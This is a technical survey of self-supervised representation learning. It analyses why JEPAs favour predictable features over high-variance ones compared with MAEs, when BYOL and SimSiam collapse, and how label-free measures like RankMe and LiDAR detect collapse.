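Suppose a feature has value $x$ in the input view and $y$ in the target view, both averaging zero over the dataset. As in the two-weight model, let $c = \mathbb{E}[xy]$ be the feature's covariance between the views, and let $a = \mathbb{E}[x^2]$. The best predictor weight in that model is the feature's regression coefficient, $\rho = c/a$. Littwin and colleagues call features with a high $\rho$ influential.

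Doubling a feature's contrast in both views multiplies $c$ by four but leaves $\rho$ unchanged. Adding independent noise to the input view lowers $\rho$ without changing $c$. If the feature has the same variance in both views, $\rho$ is the feature's correlation between the two views.

### The deep linear model

The encoder in this model is a product of $L$ matrices, and the predictor is one more matrix. The model uses no weight decay or EMA target. Littwin and colleagues make three assumptions so that each feature evolves separately.

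1. The covariance matrix of the input view and the covariance matrix between the views are both diagonal, with positive entries.
2. Every weight matrix starts as a rotation or reflection multiplied by $\epsilon^{1/L}$, so the whole encoder starts with size $\epsilon$, a small number.
3. The initial weights line up with the features. For a JEPA this means a diagonal predictor, and for an MAE it means that the decoder and encoder multiply to a diagonal matrix.

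Let $w$ be the encoder's weight on one feature. Its rates of change, up to a constant factor, are

$$\text{JEPA: } \dot w = c\,w^{3-1/L}-a\,w^3,\qquad \text{MAE: } \dot w = c\,w^{2-1/L}-a\,w^3 .$$

With one layer, the JEPA equation is the balanced curve from the linear theory without weight decay. The JEPA and MAE equations differ only in one exponent, because a JEPA's target is $wy$ rather than the MAE's $y$, which adds a factor of $w$ to the growth term.

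That factor explains the preference for high $\rho$. The second term in each equation slows growth, and its size relative to the first is

$$\text{JEPA: } \frac{w^{1/L}}{\rho},\qquad \text{MAE: } \frac{w^{1+1/L}}{\rho}.$$

For a three-layer encoder with $w = 0.001$, the JEPA ratio is 40% if $\rho = 0.25$ and 13% if $\rho = 0.75$, so noisy features grow more slowly from the start. The corresponding MAE ratios are 0.04% and 0.013%, so noise has little effect until the weight is much larger. With a single layer, the JEPA ratios are also below 1%, so the preference depends on depth in this model.

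### A strong, noisy feature and a weak, predictable one

Suppose feature A has $c = 1$ and $a = 4$, so $\rho = 0.25$. It varies a lot, but much of that variation is noise. Feature B has $c = 0.75$ and $a = 1$, so $\rho = 0.75$.

Littwin and colleagues calculate how long each feature takes to reach a fixed fraction of its final weight. For small $\epsilon$, the times are approximately

$$t_{\text{JEPA}} \approx \frac1c\sum_{n=1}^{2L-1}\frac{L}{n\,\rho^{2L-n-1}\,\epsilon^{n/L}},\qquad t_{\text{MAE}} \approx \frac{L}{c\,(L-1)\,\epsilon^{(L-1)/L}} .$$

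The MAE formula applies to two or more layers. With one layer, the time is about $|\log\epsilon|/c$. For a starting value of $\epsilon = 0.001$, the formulas give these times in the model's arbitrary units.

| Encoder layers | JEPA: A | JEPA: B | MAE: A | MAE: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,333 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 26,100 | 30,000 | 63 | 84 |
| 3 | 123,300 | 96,300 | 150 | 200 |

The MAE always learns the strong feature first. The JEPA does too with one or two layers, but with three it learns the predictable feature first. The formula is only approximate at this value of $\epsilon$, but solving the three-layer JEPA equation exactly gives the same learning order. If a feature counts as learned when it reaches half its final weight, the learning times are about 116,000 for A and 96,300 for B.

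The final weights differ as well. Setting the rates to zero gives $w = \rho^L$ for a JEPA and $w = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for an MAE. With three layers, the JEPA ends with weights of 0.016 on A and 0.42 on B, while the MAE ends with 0.35 and 0.81. A JEPA therefore suppresses noisy features even after it has finished learning them, and deeper JEPAs suppress them more.

### Does the preference really need depth?

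The reversal also depends on the initial weights. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the three-layer JEPA learns A first again, because the growth term is then much larger than the term that contains the noise. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, covariance alone determines the order at any fixed depth.

Depth matters here largely because Littwin and colleagues hold the overall starting weight of the encoder fixed, so each layer of a deeper encoder starts with larger weights. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, each layer's weight starts at 0.001 with one layer, 0.032 with two and 0.1 with three. The predictor starts with the same weight as each layer, and a larger predictor weight makes the error more sensitive to noise in the input.

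A shallow encoder can show the same preference if its predictor starts larger, so depth is not the only way to produce it. In the two-weight model, the encoder weight changes at the rate $pw(c-ap)$. With $p = 0.3$, this is $-0.06w$ for the noisy feature A and $+0.135w$ for the predictable feature B, so A shrinks while B grows. In the ratio $c/(ap)$ from the analysis by De Melo Costa and colleagues, $c/a$ is the regression coefficient $\rho$, so a small encoder weight grows only if $\rho$ exceeds $p$.

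### How far the result extends

To see whether the special initial weights matter, Littwin and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks on artificial data, starting from ordinary random weights. The JEPA and the MAE learned features in the same order when features with higher covariance also had higher $\rho$, and in opposite orders when features with higher covariance had lower $\rho$.

They also describe a simple model of video that produces such a conflict. Each frame is a sum of fixed images whose brightness changes over time, plus noise. If an image has squared size $q$, its brightness has correlation $\gamma$ between frames and the noise in that part of the frame has variance $s^2$, then

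$$c = \gamma q,\qquad \rho = \frac{\gamma q}{q+s^2}.$$

For example, two images could both have $q = 1$. If the first has $\gamma = 0.99$ and $s = 1$, then $c = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.50$. If the second has $\gamma = 0.95$ and $s = 0.5$, then $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.76$. The first has slightly higher covariance, but the second is much easier to predict from a noisy frame.

Not all data create this conflict. In a model of random masking with equal noise everywhere, $c$ and $\rho$ both rise with a feature's strength, so the two methods should learn features in the same order. The orders can differ when some features are noisier than others.

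The theory has not been extended to nonlinear networks, although researchers already use it to reason about them. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), which describes a model for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, uses the formulas but states that they have not been proved to hold for its encoder.

### Do real networks learn features one at a time?

In the equations above, a weight stays near its small initial value for a long time and then grows quickly, so features whose weights grow at different times should appear in separate steps. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) reports such steps in methods whose loss penalises collapse.

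They first solved a linear version of Barlow Twins, whose loss pushes the correlation matrix between the two views' embeddings towards the identity. In this simplified version, a direction with covariance $\gamma_j$ and a small initial weight $s_j(0)$ appears at about

$$\tau_j = \frac{-\log\!\big(s_j(0)^2\,\gamma_j\big)}{8\gamma_j}.$$

With initial weights of 0.001, this gives 1.7 for feature A and 2.4 for feature B. The simplified loss depends only on the covariance between views, so the strong, noisy feature is learned first, as it is in an MAE. The original Barlow Twins also rescales each coordinate by its variance, so noise would have some effect there.

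The order in which the model learns features can permanently determine which ones the encoder keeps. Starting from small random weights, this model fills its $d$ embedding dimensions with the $d$ directions of highest covariance and then stops. The loss rules out collapse, but other sets of directions would also bring it to zero, so the set the model learns depends on the path of training.

Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 encoders on STL-10 with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. When the initial weights were small, the embeddings gained dimensions in clear steps, and so did the hidden layers that users normally keep. With ordinary initial weights and learning rates, the steps were less sharp, and Barlow Twins and VICReg may have learned a few directions at a time.

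They add in a footnote that they did not immediately see stepwise learning with BYOL. They report no thorough search, so BYOL may still learn this way, but the best evidence from deep networks comes from methods that do not rely on a stop-gradient to prevent collapse. For BYOL and SimSiam, stepwise learning is still mainly a prediction of linear models.

### Latent prediction and reconstruction under noise

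Littwin and colleagues also compared the two approaches on ImageNet, using an MAE and I-JEPA, an image model that predicts the embeddings of hidden regions. They trained both with the same kind of masking on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They then filtered the images in two ways, one keeping the strongest directions of pixel variation, which account for 75% of the variance, and the other keeping the weak directions that make up the remaining 25%.

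Throughout training, the embeddings of the full and weak-direction images were more similar in I-JEPA than in the MAE, while those of the full and strong-direction images were less similar. I-JEPA thus seems to rely less than the MAE on the features that dominate pixel variance. This fits the theory but tests it only indirectly, because pixel variance is neither $c$ nor $\rho$, and the experiment did not measure how well one region predicts another.

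*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the optimum of a loss instead of the path of training. It solves two linear problems exactly. In the first, an encoder matches the embeddings of two views under the constraint that its output coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. In the second, an encoder and decoder reconstruct the original data from one altered view.

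Suppose the features are independent and the encoder can keep only some of them. Let $G$ be a feature's variance between data points and $S$ its total variance, including variance from augmentation. The exact solutions keep the features with the largest $G/S$ under joint embedding and the largest $G^2/S$ under reconstruction. $G/S$ is the coefficient from regressing one augmented view of the feature on another. $G^2/S$ multiplies this coefficient by $G$, so it also depends on how much the feature varies between data points.

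Three made-up features show the consequences.

| Feature | $G$ | $S$ | Joint-embedding score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, slightly altered by augmentation | 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Irrelevant and strong, altered by augmentation | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Irrelevant and weak, unaltered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Suppose the data contain a useful feature, a strong irrelevant feature and a weak irrelevant one, and the model can keep only one of them. Reconstruction keeps the strong irrelevant feature, while joint embedding keeps the weak irrelevant one. If the data contain only the useful feature and one irrelevant feature, reconstruction works better when the irrelevant feature is weak, and joint embedding works better when it is strong. Van Assel and colleagues reach this conclusion in general, and recommend joint embedding when irrelevant features are strong.

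In further experiments with nonlinear networks, BYOL and DINO, another method that learns from an EMA target, were considerably more robust to severe data corruption than an MAE. The methods also differ in how they create views, so the result does not isolate the effect of predicting embeddings. The mathematics also assumes an explicit constraint against collapse, which BYOL does not have, so it describes what BYOL would learn if its predictor and stop-gradient acted like that constraint.

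### When the predictable feature is the wrong one

The third feature in the table shows the main drawback of this preference. Augmentation never changes it, so its value in one view perfectly predicts its value in the other, and joint embedding ranks it above the useful feature. A logo that stays on screen throughout a video would have the same advantage. In the video model it has $\gamma = 1$ and no noise, so $\rho = 1$, however little it reveals about the action. Littwin and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why JEPAs are vulnerable to spurious features and slowly changing features.

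Van Assel and colleagues prove that a linear supervised model learns to ignore irrelevant noise as the number of labelled examples grows, whatever the augmentations, because the labels show which features matter. But both self-supervised methods need augmentations that vary the irrelevant features enough, however much data they have. In one demonstration, heavy fog in CIFAR-10 images damaged VICReg's embeddings much more than those of a supervised network, and adding fog-like noise to the augmentations made the classes easier to separate.

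Conversely, training may give too little weight to a useful feature because it is hard to predict. For example, a small object that identifies the scene may appear in only one of the two crops, which lowers the feature's regression coefficient. With a five-layer encoder, the deep linear model gives a final weight of 0.59 to a feature with $\rho = 0.9$ but only 0.03 to one with $\rho = 0.5$. Weight decay, which the model leaves out, could remove the second feature entirely.

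## When does training collapse after all?

BYOL and SimSiam can collapse even with a stop-gradient and a trained predictor. This can happen when the predictor is restricted, when its initial weights are too large, or when the encoder is too small for its data. A collapsed model can still have a low loss, so the loss alone may not reveal these failures.

### A symmetric predictor without an EMA target

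Tian and colleagues trained BYOL on STL-10 for 100 epochs with a linear predictor, which they either left unconstrained or forced to be a symmetric matrix. They also varied which weights had weight decay.

| Weight decay on | EMA target | Symmetric predictor | Ordinary predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and predictor | Yes | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Encoder and predictor | No | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| Predictor only | Yes | 71.9% | 70.5% |
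| Predictor only | No | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Neither | Yes | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Neither | No | 43.0% | 71.4% |

The symmetric predictor works well with an EMA target but usually fails without one. A score of 36.6% is well above the 10% expected by chance, but an untrained network of the same type reached 28.8% in Imbue's tests on these images. The failure is clearer on ImageNet, where SimSiam scored 0.1% with a symmetric linear predictor and 68.1% with an ordinary one.

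Applying weight decay only to the predictor keeps the symmetric version from collapsing. Tian and colleagues explain this with their alignment condition, which requires the matrix $K$ to stay positive. The predictor then grows more slowly than the encoder, which makes the condition easier to meet. They also correctly predicted that a faster-learning predictor would help.

The running example with $a = 1.5$ and $c = 1$ doesn't support the explanation for weight decay. Suppose both weights start at 0.06 and weight decay, where applied, is 0.05. When $p$ reaches 0.2, $K$ is $-0.035$ if both networks decay, about $-0.07$ if only the predictor does and $-0.11$ if neither does. The condition fails in all three cases, and the case that works on STL-10 is not the one closest to meeting it. The theory also assumes a symmetric predictor, so it can't explain why an ordinary predictor avoids collapse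 without an EMA target.

### Encoders that are too small for their data

Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, trained SimSiam on ImageNet with encoders of different sizes. A ResNet-50 reached 68.1% linear-probe accuracy, but a ResNet-18 reached only 30.0% and a ResNet-34 only 16.8%. The ResNet-18 was capable of more, since it reached 47.6% with BYOL and 53.8% with the contrastive method MoCo-v3.

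SimSiam works well with a ResNet-18 on the much simpler CIFAR-10 images, so Li and colleagues suspected that the size of the network relative to its data was responsible. They trained on random subsets of ImageNet, from 1% to 100% of the images, always for 500,000 steps. The ResNet-18 did best with 5% of the images and the ResNet-34 with 10%. Beyond those amounts, more data made the encoders worse. Overfitting can't explain this, because training and validation losses were almost identical for every subset of 10% or more.

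The embeddings had partly collapsed. In the ResNet-18 trained on 5% of ImageNet or more, about 80 of the 512 singular values had dropped to zero. Chen and He's check, which measures how much each coordinate varies, can miss this because two coordinates can both vary while carrying the same information. Li and colleagues therefore arranged the singular values from largest to smallest and averaged their running totals:

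$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_i}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_d}.$$

With four dimensions, the measure is 0.625 when all the singular values are equal and 0.875 when two are equal and the other two are zero. With hundreds of dimensions, it ranges from about 0.5 when all the values are equal to 1 when a single direction holds all the variation.

Across 22 ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 models, a linear formula combining this collapse measure with the SimSiam loss explained 95% of the variation in linear-probe accuracy. The loss alone explained 6% and the collapse measure alone 21%. The collapse measure helps show whether a low loss comes from good matching or from lost information. But Li and colleagues fitted the formula to the same 22 models, so it may predict new ones less accurately.

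They also compared networks with different shapes.

| Network | Output dimensions | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 11.7 million | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 21.8 million | 16.8% |
| 50 layers, narrow blocks | 512 | 31.9 million | 17.5% |
| 26 layers, wide blocks | 2,048 | 16.0 million | 61.7% |
| 26 layers, wide blocks, double width | 2,048 | 39.6 million | 62.6% |
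| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 25.6 million | 68.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that width matters more than depth or the number of parameters, perhaps because a deep, narrow network can lose information at every layer. But the successful networks also have four times the output size. Doubling the width without changing the output size added only 0.9 points, so the output size may be what matters. All the networks used settings chosen for a ResNet-50, and better tuning might have helped the smaller ones.

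### Training on one part of the data at a time

Since small subsets caused little collapse, Li and colleagues tried feeding ImageNet to the encoder in small chunks. In their single-pass method, they split the images into 100 chunks, trained on each for 5,000 steps and then discarded it. They still trained on each image about 100 times, but all within one short stretch of training. A cumulative version adds each new chunk to the old ones, and a hybrid trains on 40 chunks one at a time before switching to the whole dataset.

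| Order of the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary epochs | 30.0% | 16.8% | 68.1% |
| Cumulative | 33.0% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| Single pass | 44.5% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| Hybrid | 48.3% | 50.3% | 67.6% |

The single pass prevents collapse in the small networks, but it hurts the ResNet-50, which wasn't collapsing and now forgets earlier images. The hybrid avoids most of this harm. Its embeddings start to collapse again immediately after the switch, but then recover. Li and colleagues say that more work is needed to explain why the order matters so much.

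Small encoders performed better when they were trained to reproduce the outputs of a ResNet-50 that had been trained with SimSiam. This gave 58.9% accuracy with a ResNet-18 and 62.5% with a ResNet-34. The small networks can evidently represent much better features than they learn when trained directly with SimSiam.

### When an encoder near zero can grow

The analysis by De Melo Costa and colleagues, which predicts whether a tiny encoder grows or shrinks back to zero, also covers EMA targets. In the two-weight model, let $w$ be the encoder's weight, $v$ the target's and $\beta$ the speed at which the target follows. As before, we hold the predictor $p$ fixed:

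$$\dot w = cp\,v-ap^2w,\qquad \dot v = \beta(w-v).$$

The first term is the drive and the second is the decay. Write $\sigma = ap^2$ for the strength of the decay and $\mu$ for the ratio of drive to decay, so that

$$\mu = \frac{cp}{ap^2} = \frac{c}{ap}.$$

If both weights change in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, then $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$\lambda^2+(\beta+\sigma)\lambda+\beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0 .$$

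The product of the two solutions is $\beta\sigma(1-\mu)$, which is negative when $\mu$ exceeds 1, so one solution is positive and the encoder grows. When $\mu$ is below 1, both solutions describe shrinkage and the encoder collapses. This matches the two earlier starting points, where $\mu$ is 6.7 and 0.33.

Starting with a smaller predictor gives a larger $\mu$, but weight decay $\eta$ raises the threshold $\mu$ must exceed from 1 to $1+\eta/\sigma$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.1$, the threshold is 4.3 and the encoder escapes collapse. Halving $p$ to 0.05 doubles $\mu$ to 13.3 but raises the threshold to 14.3, so the encoder collapses. Training can therefore collapse when the predictor starts too small, as well as when it starts too large.

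De Melo Costa and colleagues also tested the criterion in linear simulations that trained the predictor along with the encoder. Applied to the initial weights, the criterion correctly predicted escape or collapse in all 104 runs when the predictor and encoder learned at the same rate. When the predictor learned ten times faster, the criterion was correct in 102 of 104 runs.

### How many directions can escape

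With several dimensions, each pair of a data direction and an embedding direction has its own $\mu$, which in the simplest case is the data direction's $c/a$ divided by the predictor's multiplier for the embedding direction. Suppose three data directions have $c/a$ values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the predictor has multipliers of 0.3 and 0.8 for two embedding directions.

| $c/a$ | $\mu$ with multiplier 0.3 | $\mu$ with multiplier 0.8 |
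|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Three combinations exceed 1, and they involve two data directions and two embedding directions. De Melo Costa and colleagues prove that the growing part of the encoder's matrix has rank at most the smaller of these two counts, which is 2 here. If the multiplier of 0.8 rose to 1, the value of 1.13 would fall to 0.90. Only one embedding direction could then grow, so the encoder would avoid complete collapse but still undergo dimensional collapse.

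The proof assumes a fixed predictor that doesn't mix these directions, and it gives only an upper limit on how many dimensions the embeddings use. They may use far fewer, because in the linear model the fastest direction eventually dominates.

Experiments to test the theory used JEPAs with linear encoders, trained on the tabular datasets helena, aloi and jannis. The runs varied the predictor's initial scale from 0.0001 to 10 and the fraction of columns visible to the encoder from 0.1% to 80%. Of 810 planned runs, 804 finished. Performance dropped sharply near the predicted boundary at $\mu = 1$.

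De Melo Costa and colleagues then compared a version of the rank limit with the effective rank of the final embeddings, a smooth count of the dimensions in use. The rank correlation was 0.91 on helena, 0.91 on aloi and 0.62 on jannis. The largest $\mu$ alone gave weaker correlations of 0.84, 0.49 and 0.47, so counting the directions adds information. They suggest that the theory predicts less well on jannis because several of its strongest data directions have nearly equal variance and mix easily. With only three datasets, they treat this as a hypothesis.

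### A lower loss with worse embeddings

The same experiments show how misleading the loss can be. This table averages the runs in which the encoder received a large share of the columns. Accuracy is rescaled within each dataset so that it can be averaged across the three datasets.

| Initial scale of the predictor | Final loss | Effective rank | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.098 | 16.3 | 0.87 |
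| Medium | 0.069 | 14.3 | 0.79 |
| High | 0.031 | 5.9 | 0.59 |

Anyone choosing among these settings by their loss would pick the worst.

De Melo Costa and colleagues also tested T-JEPA, a nonlinear, transformer-based version for tabular data. On jannis and helena, its standard form reached an average loss of 0.000 in configurations that are safe according to the theory. But the effective rank fell from 7.1 to 4.2 during training, and accuracy was 28.2%. In configurations classed as risky, the loss was 0.048, the effective rank 4.3 and accuracy 27.2%. The embeddings deteriorated about equally on both sides of the predicted boundary. A criterion for when a linear model leaves zero does not guarantee that a nonlinear network will keep its dimensions for the rest of training.

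### Starting the predictor close to the identity

De Melo Costa and colleagues propose ResidualPred, a transformer predictor that initially leaves the encoder's embeddings almost unmixed. A transformer updates each image patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches. Ordinary initialization makes this average nearly uniform, which makes the vectors more alike. ResidualPred adds 10 to each visible patch's score for itself before the scores are converted to weights. With 54 visible patches, this raises a patch's weight on itself from about 2% to 99.8%.

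This change improved T-JEPA in configurations classed as risky, from 8.6% to 21.3% on helena and from 43.4% to 46.9% on jannis. It also helped I-JEPA on images.

| Data | Standard predictor | ResidualPred |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 40.9% |
| STL-10 | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 37.1% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, 30 epochs | 25.2% | 31.7% |

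The gain on the full set of ImageNet classes shrank when training lasted 90 epochs, and no experiment used I-JEPA's official full-length recipe. Faster early learning might therefore account for part of the improvement. Standard I-JEPA had not collapsed completely, since its effective rank on ImageNet was 107, versus 189 for ResidualPred.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also incomplete. De Melo Costa and colleagues could not distinguish the two predictors by their estimated drive at initialisation. After they trained only the predictor for a few steps, the drive was higher for ResidualPred in all nine comparisons. When they froze ResidualPred at its initial weights, the embeddings collapsed and the whole gain disappeared. In the running example, a predictor fixed at the identity has $p = 1$ and $\mu = 0.67$, so it would also cause collapse. Starting near the identity seems to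 help because the predictor can quickly learn something better from there.

### Does an EMA target prevent collapse or only slow it?

In Tian and colleagues' account, an EMA target helps directions escape by preserving alignment. This seems to conflict with De Melo Costa and colleagues' finding that the target normally affects only the speed. In their equation for $\lambda$, $\beta$ multiplies the last term but can't change its sign. For the two starting values of $p$, the equation gives these long-run growth rates near zero.

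| Target | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Copied at every step, as in SimSiam | 0.085 | −4.0 |
| EMA with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.051 | −0.066 |
| EMA with $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.019 | −0.0067 |

A slow target delays both growth and collapse, but it delays collapse far more. The outcome near zero stays the same.

Other evidence suggests that the target's speed can change the outcome. In 10,000 linear simulations by Ponce and colleagues, training collapsed less often with an EMA target than without one. When Tian and colleagues removed the EMA target from BYOL with an ordinary two-layer predictor, accuracy on STL-10 fell from 78.9% to 66.0%. Li and colleagues found no dimensional collapse in a ResNet-18 they trained with BYOL. They credit BYOL's EMA target, but BYOL and SimSiam usually differ in other ways too.

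Different assumptions can explain much of the disagreement. The result that EMA affects only speed applies to an encoder already close to zero, where the predictor hardly changes. When the encoder is further from zero, a slower collapse gives the predictor time to change. This happens from the earlier bad starting point, $w = 0.5$ and $p = 2$, with weight decay of 0.05. Without an EMA target, the encoder shrinks more than a billionfold before weight decay has made the predictor small enough for the encoder to grow, and the run collapses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target never falls below about 0.2 and keeps pulling the encoder up. Once the predictor has shrunk, the encoder grows to the useful solution, 0.612.

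Without weight decay, training from this starting point collapses at any target speed, because $w^2-p^2$ stays constant and rules out the useful solution. Ponce and colleagues' simulations included weight decay and random initial weights, so rescues of this kind could explain at least part of the lower collapse rate with EMA.

De Melo Costa and colleagues identify another exception, which can occur even near zero. An asymmetric predictor can rotate embeddings as well as rescale them, and the drive then has complex eigenvalues. If $\gamma$ is such an eigenvalue, the encoder escapes when

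$$\mathrm{Re}\,\gamma+\frac{\beta\,(\mathrm{Im}\,\gamma)^2}{(\beta+\sigma)^2} > \sigma .$$

Suppose the predictor halves the embeddings and rotates them by 45 degrees, again with $a = 1.5$ and $c = 1$. The right-hand side is 0.375. The left-hand side is 0.354 without an EMA target, 0.409 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.362 with $\beta = 0.01$. The encoder therefore escapes only with $\beta = 0.1$, the target of intermediate speed.

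Neither exception fully explains why the symmetric predictor needed an EMA target on STL-10. A symmetric predictor cannot rotate embeddings, and the predictor-only rows in the first table show that it can work without an EMA target when the encoder has no weight decay. If the covariance between the views is also symmetric, De Melo Costa and colleagues prove that the target's speed cannot affect whether the encoder leaves zero, even when the predictor and the data are not aligned. The EMA target's benefit on STL-10 must therefore arise when the encoder is further from zero, or come from something the linear model omits. Two possible explanations are the misalignment during growth that Tian and colleagues describe and the slow learning of weak directions that Halvagal and colleagues identified.

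## How can collapse be detected without labels?

The loss that BYOL and SimSiam minimise can't reveal collapse, because it is lowest when every image has the same embedding. A linear probe can reveal collapse but needs labels, which people training on a new kind of data often lack. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that use only the embeddings. These easily detect complete collapse and often detect dimensional collapse, but they are much less reliable at predicting how useful an encoder is.

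### The spread of each coordinate

The simplest measure, which Chen and He used for SimSiam, is the standard deviation of each coordinate of the unit-length embeddings. It is zero at complete collapse and about $1/\sqrt d$ when the embeddings point evenly in all directions, because the squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and so average $1/d$.

This measure can miss dimensional collapse. Suppose an encoder maps half the images to $(1,1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$ and the other half to the opposite point. Every coordinate is then $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, so the spread has exactly its healthy value even though the embeddings lie on a single line.

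### Effective rank and RankMe

Effective rank does detect this failure. Put the embeddings of many images in a matrix, one per row, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$, which measure how far the embeddings extend in each independent direction. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}.$$

If all $d$ singular values are equal, the effective rank is $d$. For the values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares $p_i$ are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the effective rank is 3.36. For 7.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is 1.22. The exact rank is 4 in both cases. In the example with two opposite points, the effective rank is 1.

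Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed using effective rank to predict accuracy. They compute it on the projector's output rather than on its inputs, usually called features. They argue that low-rank inputs limit how closely a linear probe can fit the labels, because the probe's scores have at most the rank of its inputs plus one.

The theoretical argument for RankMe applies more strictly to squared error than to accuracy. If an encoder placed each class at its own point on a circle, a linear probe could identify any number of classes from two dimensions. The evidence for RankMe is therefore mainly experimental.

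Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with SimCLR, DINO, VICReg and two variants of VICReg. Within each method, higher rank generally went with higher linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and other datasets. But on a dataset of car photographs, the highest-rank VICReg model was not the most accurate. They conclude that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy, and advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method. Their experiments did not include BYOL or SimSiam. For SimSiam, Li and colleagues' collapse measure predicted accuracy well only when combined with the loss.

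A high effective rank isn't enough to show that embeddings are useful, because it measures how evenly they spread, whatever they encode. Two directions with singular values of 10 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.36. Multiplying the weaker direction by 10 raises the effective rank to 2 without adding any information, and a linear probe could undo the change by adjusting its weights.

### How fast the spectrum decays

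Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, propose a measure for which higher is not always better. They sort the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix from largest to smallest and fit a power law,

$$\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha},$$

by drawing a straight line through $\log\lambda_j$ plotted against $\log j$. If $\alpha = 0$, all directions vary equally, and a large $\alpha$ means that a few directions dominate. He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, similarly treat the decay exponent as a scale from evenly spread features to collapsed ones.

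Agrawal and colleagues argue that the best value of $\alpha$ is close to 1, as in recordings from the visual cortex of mice and monkeys. In their analysis of linear regression, a large $\alpha$ makes a probe slow to train, while a small $\alpha$ weakens the guarantee on the probe's error for new data.

They tested this on layers of VGG networks, ResNets and vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. On STL-10 they report a correlation of $-0.922$ between $\alpha$ and accuracy, both for layers with $\alpha$ above 1 and for layers with $\alpha$ below 1. If accuracy peaks at 1, the correlation should be positive below 1, so one of the figures may be a misprint, or both may use the distance from 1 instead of $\alpha$ itself. The earlier *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) included BYOL and also reported better generalisation when $\alpha$ was near 1.

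Garrido and colleagues found no such trend among their self-supervised models. They also found that collapsed embeddings do not follow a power law, so the measure is least trustworthy when collapse has occurred. Suppose 100 equal eigenvalues are followed by many near zero. A line fitted to the first 100 gives $\alpha = 0$, as if there were no collapse, while a line fitted to all of them gives a much larger value.

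They then used both measures to choose training settings without labels. The table shows some of the resulting ImageNet accuracies.

| Setting varied | Best, chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 59.5% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4% | 72.4% | 66.2% |

Across all nine settings they varied, RankMe's choices were on average less than half a point below the best.

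### How LiDAR separates information from noise

An encoder can raise its effective rank by responding to details that change from one view to the next, such as the exact position of a crop. These details add dimensions but do little to identify the image the view came from. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to exclude these details by comparing how much embeddings differ between images with how much they differ between views of the same image.

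Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the images' average embeddings, and $\Sigma_w$ the average covariance of the views around their own image's average. With a small constant $\delta$ to keep the inverse stable, LiDAR is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues of

$$(\Sigma_w+\delta I)^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,(\Sigma_w+\delta I)^{-1/2}.$$

When the directions are independent, each eigenvalue is the variance between images divided by the variance between views. If two informative directions have variances of 4 and 1 between images, and 1 and 0.25 between views, both ratios are 4 and LiDAR is 2. A third direction of pure noise, with a variance of 4 between views and none between images, has a ratio of 0. Adding it leaves LiDAR at 2 but raises the effective rank of the views' embeddings from 1.89 to 2.89. Thilak and colleagues prove that adding independent noise in this way cannot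 raise LiDAR appreciably if $\delta$ is small.

They compared LiDAR with RankMe using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that a measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A value of 0.82 means about 91% of pairs are in the right order. The middle column shows RankMe computed on the same kind of altered views as LiDAR. Like I-JEPA, data2vec predicts the embeddings of masked parts of its input.

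| Models | RankMe | RankMe on altered views | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

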